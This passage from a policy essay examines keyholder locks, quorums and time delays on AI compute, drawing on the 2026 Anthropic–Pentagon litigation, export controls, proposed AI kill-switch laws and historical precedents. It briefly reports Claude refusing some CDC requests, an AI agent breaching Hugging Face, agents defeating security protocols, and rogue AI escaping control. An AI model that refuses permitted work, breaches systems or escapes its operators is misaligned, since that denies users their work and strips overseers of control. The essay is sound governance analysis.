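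Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it, which made sense for a government that had other AI suppliers. Excluding keyholders wouldn't help a government that wanted to use the only cluster in the country that was large enough, because the chips would stay locked. That government would have to compel the keyholders to sign or find a legal way to replace them.

### Refusing, and refusing in public

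Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because Congress requires challenges to designations under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, before Judge Rita Lin in California.

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She relied heavily on the timing. The Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years, and the private talks had stayed polite. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed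 the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view of the second designation, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

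The judges' disagreement matters for anyone planning to refuse an order. If Lin is right, a keyholder who explains a refusal in public may provoke the government but also gains some constitutional protection. On the D.C. Circuit's view, the government can exclude a supplier for the refusal itself, even if the supplier never publicizes it. The designers of an automatic trigger would be in an even weaker position, because a locked chip expresses no opinion. They could probably claim retaliation only for things they had said themselves.

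Lin also found that the government had broken its own procedures. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before announcing the punishment, and its records contained no discussion of milder measures. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do other business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

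### When being unable to interfere helped

Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two executives, who said that a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Anthropic can't reach it, alter it or shut it down. Changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

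The government produced no evidence against this. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael still said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to shut off or alter Claude. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin took these changes as a sign that officials had decided on the punishment first and looked for reasons afterwards.

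Owners of offshore trusts claimed they couldn't return money when judges ordered them to. Anthropic, by contrast, could have met the Pentagon's demand at any moment by signing the contract, but it couldn't interfere with a model already in use. The equivalent for compute would be a cluster that keyholders can't shut off once they have released it. Keyholders could cite this inability if officials accused them of holding the armed forces hostage, but it wouldn't excuse them for withholding the compute in the first place.

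Anthropic also had to sue before it learned what the Pentagon was worried about. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it the memorandum beforehand. An inability protects people only if the other side knows about it, so keyholders would do well to let the government's engineers inspect the lock years before any dispute.

### Why the same argument failed in Washington

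The D.C. Circuit case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained" financial risk and were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

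The ruling differs from the one in California largely because the two laws are worded differently. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, among other things. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word required a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that they didn't matter.

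Anthropic also told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small news site, says the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had said at the hearing in May that even without a kill switch, the government would worry about an unpredictable model. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said there was a real prospect of "new red lines".

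The two courts had largely the same facts about updates. Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it, so concerns about future models were not urgent. The Pentagon could decline a version it distrusted, but it would then be using an older model while its rivals moved on, and AI improves so quickly that even a year's delay is a serious handicap. So Anthropic had influence over the models the Pentagon would want to use next year, even though it had no control over the version already in use.

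The majority had further reasons for doubt, because Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself, and these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had looked at one case, in which a version of Claude for commercial customers refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. She noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

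The judges also disagreed about an Anthropic executive's question to a military contractor. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, the executive asked about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain. In Lin's view, asking probing questions doesn't make a supplier an adversary, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he didn't object to that use of Claude. Keyholders would have to ask similar questions, and under the D.C. Circuit's approach, those questions could become evidence that the keyholders are unreliable.

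### What the Washington ruling could mean for locked chips

Chips need firmware updates and eventually replacement, though they aren't retrained every few months. Even a lock wired into a chip's circuitry wouldn't bind the next generation, whose designers could tighten it, loosen it or leave it out. A government could therefore make the D.C. Circuit's argument about a cluster that nobody can alter, because the government would depend on those designers for the replacement. Compute licences are even more exposed to the argument, since the signers can withhold the compute at every renewal.

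The court's reading of "deny" may be a bigger problem. A compute lock exists to prevent people from using chips without approval, so the word describes it better than it describes Claude. If declining to allow a use counts as denial regardless of motive, the Pentagon could probably designate a chip with a keyholder lock as a supply-chain risk. Nobody has yet applied the law to such chips.

A designation wouldn't open the lock. The 2018 Act lets agencies refuse to buy a product and bar contractors from using it in work for them, but it doesn't let them seize the product or force anyone to sign. The effect would be commercial, because a cloud company with military customers might avoid locked chips altogether rather than run two separate fleets. The clusters most useful in a power grab could then end up with no lock. Congress could prevent this by exempting the scheme in the statute that created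 it.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose what it called a "clean break", because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. That reasoning is fair for a supplier whose product runs inside many other companies' systems, but it would also let an agency reject every locked chip without checking which uses the lock blocks.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

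Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She reasoned that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 Act, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. As CCIA quotes her, the majority's definition would make any contractor a risk, even "a certainty", once it was willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. The next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or face the same label. She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes.

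If other judges adopted her view, disclosing a compute lock would do a great deal to protect it legally. A manufacturer that described the lock in its contracts and let customers inspect it would be restricting use openly. One that hid the lock, perhaps to stop a future usurper from preparing for it, would look much more like the saboteur the law was written to stop. Henderson's reasoning therefore suggests that a secret lock would be harder to defend in court, even though secrecy may make it more difficult to bypass.

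Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Anthropic says the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also says he skipped the advance notice Congress required and justified this with a single sentence citing urgency. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change his mind. Anthropic also argues that it received less protection than the government must give alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that Hegseth's attacks on its "ideology" prove retaliation.

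The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent. Lin's ruling could also change, since the government had already appealed against her earlier order and both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Both rulings can stand for now because the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

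The dates can be used to test the delays that designers might build into a compute lock. Lin first suspended the measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a case of this size. A 14-day time lock starting on the day of the announcements would have opened on 13 March, almost two weeks before any judge ruled in Anthropic's favour. A lock that stayed shut until the courts had finished would still have been shut in November, nearly nine months after the announcements. To give judges time for a first ruling, a designer probably needs a delay of at least a month, and the final ruling may still come long after the chips unlock.

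### The June export-control letter

The second dispute was much shorter. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and under US law they can cover foreign nationals inside the country as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it complied by shutting off both models for everyone, though it said it disagreed with the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after negotiating changes with the company.

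People disagreed about the government's motives. A government has an obvious interest in who can use a powerful new model, especially when companies and agencies were already using an earlier Mythos model to find weaknesses in important software. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) cited Axios interviews with White House officials and blamed a grudge Trump had held for six years. Techdirt was a fierce critic of the decision, so its account needs some caution. A keyholder could face the same uncertainty, because an order can have both a respectable legal basis and a doubtful motive, and the keyholder may have to respond before learning the real motive.

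An order about some users became a shutdown for all users because Anthropic's controls were too coarse. Many compute locks would have the same fault. If one customer uses 5 per cent of a cluster and the lock covers the whole cluster, cutting off that customer would idle 19 other chips for every chip the order concerned. Separate keys for separate parts of the cluster would help, but only if each customer's work stayed in its own part. Operators would then lose some efficiency, because they often move work around to keep every chip busy.

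Finer controls have political drawbacks too. A company that sorts its users by nationality has to collect that information, and officials could later demand it. A government could also use finer controls to cut off its opponents without affecting anyone else. The June shutdown affected every user of the two models, including people the government did not want to exclude. That may have added to the pressure to settle, though there is no direct evidence of this. Designers of a compute scheme might keep some shut-off controls coarse, so that a leader who wanted to silence one customer would have to explain the loss to all the others.

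Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the public used them through systems it controlled, but it had no such control over the models on the Pentagon's own systems. In the first dispute, officials feared that the company would switch off an AI model they depended on. In June, they used the company's control over its models to cut off public access. A keyholder who can stop a cluster remotely can protect people from whoever seizes it, but the government can also easily order that keyholder to shut it down.

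Anthropic obeyed the shut-off order in June and lost 18 days of service, but it refused the Pentagon's ultimatum and was still in court nine months later. These outcomes don't show that obedience works better than refusal, because complying with the two orders carried different risks. The company could turn the models back on once the government relented. If it had accepted "all lawful uses" and the government had then used Claude to watch millions of Americans, a later settlement could not have undone the surveillance. Complying under protest is therefore more reasonable for a shut-off order than for a release, at least when nobody's safety depends on the system. Even then, compliance has a drawback, because a dispute that ends within three weeks will rarely produce a court ruling for the next recipient to rely on.

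A quorum might have changed the February dispute more than the June one. Hegseth had to pressure one company, whose chief executive had three days to answer. Under a 5-of-9 rule, he would have needed five signatures, and the keyholders could have compared the threats they received. But he could have started with the keyholders who had the most to lose. A cloud company with billions of dollars in federal contracts is much easier to pressure than a retired judge, and a single designation could cover several companies. If five of the nine keyholders sold services to the government, the quorum would offer far less protection than its size suggests.

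## Who can overrule a refusal, and who answers for it?

Keyholders who need nothing from the government, such as retired judges, are harder to pressure, but voters also have little power over them. If nine such people block an elected president's order, the president's supporters can fairly ask who gave them the right. If a preset condition blocks the order instead, the same objection applies to the people who wrote the condition, who may have left office years before the refusal.

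### Binding voters who come later

In a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued against binding later generations. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but can't restrict how the next one does. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. The majority that had agreed to a law would then be gone, so he concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years.

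Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to drop out of frontier use within about four years, well within that limit. But Jefferson cared more about consent than the exact number of years. A government that installed an unalterable lock just before losing an election could bind its successor for most of a four-year term.

Jefferson also anticipated the objection that later voters can repeal any law they dislike. He thought repeal was a poor substitute for expiry, because factions take over legislatures and obstruct change. A lock with no surviving key is worse than a law with no expiry date, because the chips would stay locked even after parliament repealed the law behind them.

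Madison answered in February 1790 that expiring laws would unsettle property and cause bitter struggles each time they lapsed. He argued that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it, and that some burdens are fair because they mainly benefit later generations. Protection against a permanent dictatorship would be such a benefit. But if voters have no way to change a lock, leaving it in place does not show that they accept it.

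The political theorist Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he came to doubt the comparison, because constitution-makers often want to bind other people and because a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises. Hardware partly solves the problem of enforcement, since a chip keeps refusing even when officials would have ignored a constitutional clause. But it makes the problem of binding others more serious, because a party that expects to lose power could build its own preferences into the chips and call them safeguards. A useful test is whether, from the first day, the lock binds the government that adopts it.

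Stephen Holmes, a legal theorist, defended limits on majorities in a 1988 essay, *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. He argued that some rules make democratic choice possible. A majority that abolishes elections or free speech takes away the next majority's chance to change its mind. His argument supports a lock that stops a government from using AI to suppress an election. It gives much less support to a lock on all military work, or on every reorganisation of agencies, because voters could reverse those policies later. However, an order to hand a cluster to a new agency may not show whether the purpose is an ordinary reorganisation or the suppression of an election.

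### A takeover defence that a new board could not remove

Delaware's judges faced a similar problem in company law in 1998. A poison pill is a defence against a hostile takeover. If a bidder's stake passes a set level, all the other shareholders may buy new shares at a discount, which makes the bidder's stake worth much less. The board can cancel the pill, so a bidder may ask shareholders to elect a new board that will do so. Some companies therefore adopted "dead hand" pills, which only the existing directors, or successors they had approved, could cancel.

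In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers*, Delaware's Court of Chancery let a shareholder's challenge to a dead-hand pill, a takeover defence that only the old directors could cancel, go ahead. The judge reasoned that the pill gave some directors powers that others lacked, which Delaware law permits only if the company's charter provides for it. Shareholders who wanted a takeover bid to succeed might also feel forced to re-elect the old directors.

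*Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* concerned a milder version. Mentor Graphics had bid for Quickturn and planned to replace its directors. Quickturn's directors changed the pill so that a newly elected board would have to wait six months before cancelling it to help a bidder that had backed the new directors. Delaware's Supreme Court struck this down on 31 December 1998. It held that the power to negotiate a sale was too fundamental for one board to take from the next without authority in the charter. The lower court had accepted another of Quickturn's defences, a by-law that made shareholders wait about three months for a special meeting. Quickturn could therefore delay the vote, but it couldn't restrict the powers of the directors who won it.

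A preset condition that a new government can't change closely resembles a dead-hand pill, and a time lock resembles Quickturn's six-month wait. Under Delaware's approach, it matters who adopted the restriction. Shareholders vote on changes to a charter, but directors adopted these pills without a shareholder vote. By the same reasoning, a compute lock that voters approved in a constitutional referendum would have a better claim to bind the next government than one that an agency or a cloud company installed on its own.

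However, the judges were interpreting a company statute, and unhappy shareholders can sell their shares more easily than citizens can leave their country. A new government might also try to end elections, whereas a new board has no power to abolish the next shareholder vote. That risk is the main reason for having a compute lock.

### Nobody to question

Suppose a properly adopted rule accepts only certificates less than 60 days old, and the chips reject an urgent order for flood forecasting because its certificate is 61 days old. No one decided to reject this order, so ministers have no one to question or dismiss. The designers can say they didn't foresee the flood, and the operator can truthfully say it had no key.

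People accept automatic refusal in some other settings. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. Hardly anyone calls these undemocratic, but people mostly agree on which pressures are dangerous, and the plant's owner is responsible for the settings and can correct them after a needless shutdown. Part of this arrangement could be copied for a compute lock if a named office had to explain each refusal and propose changes to the rule. The office would then answer for leaving a bad rule in place, though not for a fault nobody could have known about.

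Keyholders are easier to question than an automatic system, but a quorum spreads the blame among them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". If releasing the compute takes five of nine keyholders and only four sign, any one of the other five could have released it, yet each can blame the other four who didn't sign.

### The private veto

Keyholders with discretion face the more familiar objection that unelected people are overruling elected ones. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful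 operations". In his view, officials accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and a supplier that can withhold its technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said no company should add its own policies to those Congress had passed.

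Some of this applies only to companies. Keyholders appointed by Congress under a statute would be exercising a public power, and a retired judge has no profits to protect. Thayer also assumes that the operations are lawful, which is the point in dispute when an order is contested. Still, until a court rules, an elected president has a better claim to settle the dispute than an auditor does.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) shares much of this concern. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, he argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then choose its missions. He thinks a company is free to keep its restrictions and the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. Changing suppliers wouldn't open a locked cluster, so the keyholders' veto would be considerably more powerful than Anthropic's.

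Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules, since only legislation lasts through a change of supplier or president. He asks readers to imagine a different administration in 2029 that wants to drop an AI supplier because the supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Keyholders could be just as partisan. A group that people admired for resisting one president might obstruct the next for purely political reasons.

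However, the legislature may be helping the leader. A simple majority as willing to help as Orbán's was could rewrite the rules for compute in a week.

O'Keefe (2026) offers a partial answer in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Congress would bar the executive branch from using certain AI systems for its most easily abused functions, such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments. To use one for such a function, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards and who may operate it. Congress could amend the proposal and would vote on it as an ordinary bill. A similar law for compute would keep a cluster locked until Congress approved its use by a particular agency for a particular purpose, so a leader couldn't unlock it just by citing an old, vaguely worded statute.

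A loyal majority could still approve the proposal. That approval would be hard to undo, because a later Congress would need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to withdraw it. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for especially risky approvals, which would largely solve this problem because the permission would lapse unless Congress renewed it. He also proposes a congressional research office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that the opposition would have its own experts to explain what a bill allowed, even if it couldn't stop the bill.

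O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and often deadlocked, and that relying on it could cripple the government. Deadlock would cause wrongful refusals. A Congress that obeyed the president would cause wrongful releases, so his proposal reduces the risk from a president who acts without Congress but does little about a president who controls it.

### When the government has the switch

With a government off-switch, the elected government makes the decision and the company has to obey. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the main American proposal for one on 23 July 2026. The sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to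 consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. All three are presidential appointees.

Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", which the draft defines as a system pursuing, outside a structured test, a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That definition could cover many ordinary malfunctions. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, but it could cut off individual users whom the secretary considers likely to break the law or a product's terms of service. After a real incident, a leader could try to use this power against an opposition group.

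The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so. It also exempts from public-records laws the non-public information that companies submit. The power has no expiry date, and the secretary would update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers every year.

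At least voters would know who had made the decision, and Congress could summon the secretary to explain it. But very little would stop a bad order before it took effect, which is when a quorum provides most of its protection. The two approaches might also conflict. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is a covered incident, and the draft doesn't say that the AI system has to be the one interfering. Keyholders who refused to sign a stop order might therefore count as causing an incident.

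The definition also seems to exclude the incident that preceded the bill. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, and that the bill covers neither structured tests nor unreleased models. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

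The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s government plan for telephones with encryption that officials could unlock. The plan split each chip's key between two keyholders, but both were executive branch agencies, so the split provided little protection against a president who controlled them.

California may create a second shutdown switch. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their companies' security protocols. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Only the legislature can turn these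 recommendations into law.

A state switch could stop a dangerous system that a president wanted to protect, but it would also add another way to shut a system down wrongly. If the federal government and California each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown in a given year, and acted independently, the chance of at least one wrongful order would be almost 10 per cent. If both had to agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall to 0.25 per cent, but either could then keep a dangerous system running by refusing. Congress might also restrict the states. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now proposes to keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no such text had appeared.

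*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) asks who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill clearly answers only the first question, and California's legislators would still have to choose an official and define an emergency. The government already has some of this power, as it showed in June when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when officials should use that power.

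Even an official with clear authority might be unable to carry out a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, examined how the United States could cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It found that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved wouldn't act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The system might also be hard to locate, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. The report criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

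The report by Colgan and his co-authors concerns runaway AI, not power grabs, but the legal delay would also help a company whose data centre a president wanted to shut down unfairly, as long as the president still obeyed the law. They note that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A leader could announce such an emergency to get around those obstacles, while more scrupulous officials waited for a judge.

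### What the remedies give back

Publishing the rules is the easiest way to make a compute lock more accountable. Voters can object to a condition before it blocks anything, and operators can plan around it. Published rules also show a would-be autocrat which offices to capture and which facts to arrange. But secrecy probably wouldn't prevent that for long, because a government can question the designers or order them to hand over the documents. Secrecy would be more effective at keeping the rules from the public. The private signing keys must stay secret, but the conditions and the names of the certifying offices can be public.

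Delayed amendment lets voters change the rules, but not immediately. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. Designers could require the same before anyone changes a compute lock. The requirement would also have to cover its own repeal, or a majority could abolish it first and then change everything else immediately. In Hungary, Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in both 2010 and 2014, so under such a rule he could have weakened a lock after four years. Magyar would now face a similar wait to repair one that Orbán had corrupted. A leader may also be able to shorten the delay by calling the election early, or make the election unfair.

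The effect of a sunset date depends on what expires. If the lock expires, a leader who wants the compute can prevent a renewal vote and wait. If permission to use the compute expires, the leader has to keep winning votes, and a deadlocked parliament leaves the chips locked. The second arrangement is safer against a power grab, but it lets a small faction that can block votes cut off a legitimate government. Even regular renewal may involve little scrutiny. Congress recently extended the Defense Production Act's powers through a clause in a stopgap funding bill, which members had other strong reasons to support.

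Voters might also want their representatives to be able to remove keyholders who abuse their position. But if a president can dismiss keyholders and choose their successors at will, the president can control a 5-of-9 quorum by replacing five of them. Fixed terms slow this down. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president who fills every vacancy has five appointees in the fifth year. With 18-year terms and a vacancy every two years, a president who serves two four-year terms appoints only four. A death or resignation could open a fifth seat, and a president could encourage some resignations.

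Parliament could dismiss a keyholder immediately but leave the seat empty until after the next election. Nobody can sign for an empty seat, so dismissing keyholders would never help anyone obtain a release. But it could help someone who wanted a shut-off, just as detaining keyholders could under a dead-man mechanism, so clusters that run essential services would need a rule for filling vacancies sooner.

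Reviewing each refusal would give ministers and voters an explanation, which a locked chip can't provide. The AI Kill Switch Act would be a poor model for this because the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order. An independent panel could instead publish the order, the votes and the keyholders' reasons within, say, 30 days. It would also have to record who was ill or unreachable, because a missing signature doesn't show why the keyholder didn't sign. But publishing the votes by name would give a would-be autocrat a list of the people who refused. The panel could withhold the names for a few years, though the public would then find it harder to spot a keyholder who always favoured one party.

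If the panel can also reverse a refusal, its members become the final keyholders and the government will pressure them instead. A panel that can only report is less tempting to capture, but its criticism may come too late to help. The panel should examine releases as well as refusals, because keyholders who faced an inquiry only when they refused would have a good reason to sign.

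## Can automatic refusal and human judgement be combined?

Designers can combine an automatic trigger with keyholders who keep some discretion, to prevent wrongful releases that a review panel could criticise only after someone had used the compute. The trigger may still refuse when keyholders give in to pressure, and keyholders can correct it when it refuses wrongly. The result depends largely on whether the trigger or the keyholders make the final decision, and on how long other people have to object before it takes effect.

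### A hold that people can release

In the simplest combination, the chips automatically hold an order when a warning sign appears, and keyholders then decide whether to release the compute or refuse permanently. The trigger can be crude, because a false alarm only delays the order while people look into it. A hold mainly protects against rushed decisions, such as when an order arrives at midnight and must be answered by six.

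An automatic hold seems to have kept about $1 billion from Myanmar's military government. The army seized power on 1 February 2021, appointed a new central bank governor and detained the reformist deputy governor. Three days after the coup, someone acting in the central bank's name tried to move the money out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that the Fed's safeguards blocked the transfer, and that US officials then stalled until an executive order from President Biden, a week after the attempt, let them block it indefinitely. Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, and the New York Fed would not discuss the account.

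The bank had set up these safeguards before the coup, apparently for another purpose. Free Malaysia Today's *US blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty US$1 bil Fed account* (2021), which carried the Reuters story at length, cites a source who said that payments involving Myanmar needed extra scrutiny because the country was on an international "grey list" for money laundering. The trigger therefore did not depend on who governed Myanmar, but it was good enough because officials needed only a delay. A rule that permanently refused every payment from a grey-listed country would also have stopped the junta, but it would have blocked many legitimate governments too.

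The officials were also in New York, where the junta couldn't arrest them. Its control of the central bank only let it send requests in the bank's name. Keyholders who live in the country where the power grab is happening wouldn't have that protection from arrest.

They also lacked clear authority to refuse for long. The executive order gave them that authority by naming the central bank as part of Myanmar's government. RFA's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar’s Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal* quotes a source who called this "a very deliberate addition". A compute scheme would need to settle beforehand who may turn a hold into a refusal, since keyholders can't count on stalling for a week. If the president makes that decision, the hold gives no protection against the president.

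### Refusing by doing nothing

With a dead-man mechanism, keyholders can refuse simply by not renewing the compute licence.

The UN Security Council used a similar default against Iran. In 2015 its Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If any party to the nuclear deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this "snapback" mechanism a reverse veto. A veto by any of the five permanent members normally blocks new sanctions, but here it would restore the old ones by blocking the resolution to keep them lifted.

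France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted got four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later the Council rejected a six-month delay that Russia and China supported, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia, China and Iran said that the notice was invalid, so nothing had returned. In their view, the European governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken the deal themselves. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had once used the same argument about the dispute procedure against Iran. Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant who believed there had been a serious breach. Russia's ambassador said the two sides would be "living in two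 parallel realities", The National (2025) reported.

The disagreement has made the sanctions hard to enforce. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so Russia or China can block it by objecting. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that in June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained.

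A chip is harder for a government to ignore than a resolution, because the chip stops when its licence expires even if the government thinks the expiry was improper. But the chip couldn't check whether the sender of a validly signed notice should have tried a dispute procedure first.

Keyholders could also approve conflicting rules for different chips. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for an international agreement, every approver has to sign a change to the chips' rules, but a majority can extend the current rules if negotiations fail. That prevents one approver from holding all the chips hostage. If an extension required too few signatures, however, a small group could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that number every approval so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions, though they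 leave the details to further research.

The snapback power was due to expire in October 2025, which may have encouraged the Europeans to use it while they could. Keyholders might feel the same pressure if their right to refuse were about to expire.

### Who says the condition has been met?

Designers can also fix a condition in advance but leave people to decide whether an event meets it. Banks have used both this arrangement and a mechanical one in bonds known as AT1. These bonds lose their value or turn into shares when the bank that issued them gets into serious trouble, so that investors bear losses before taxpayers do. A mechanical trigger fires when the bank's capital falls below a set ratio. With a regulator-operated trigger, officials decide that the bank would otherwise fail. They can act before the bank's accounts show the trouble, but investors find their decisions harder to predict.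 *Strengthening the going-concern role of AT1*, a brief from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that low capital thresholds and official discretion both make the bonds less useful for supporting a bank that is still in business.

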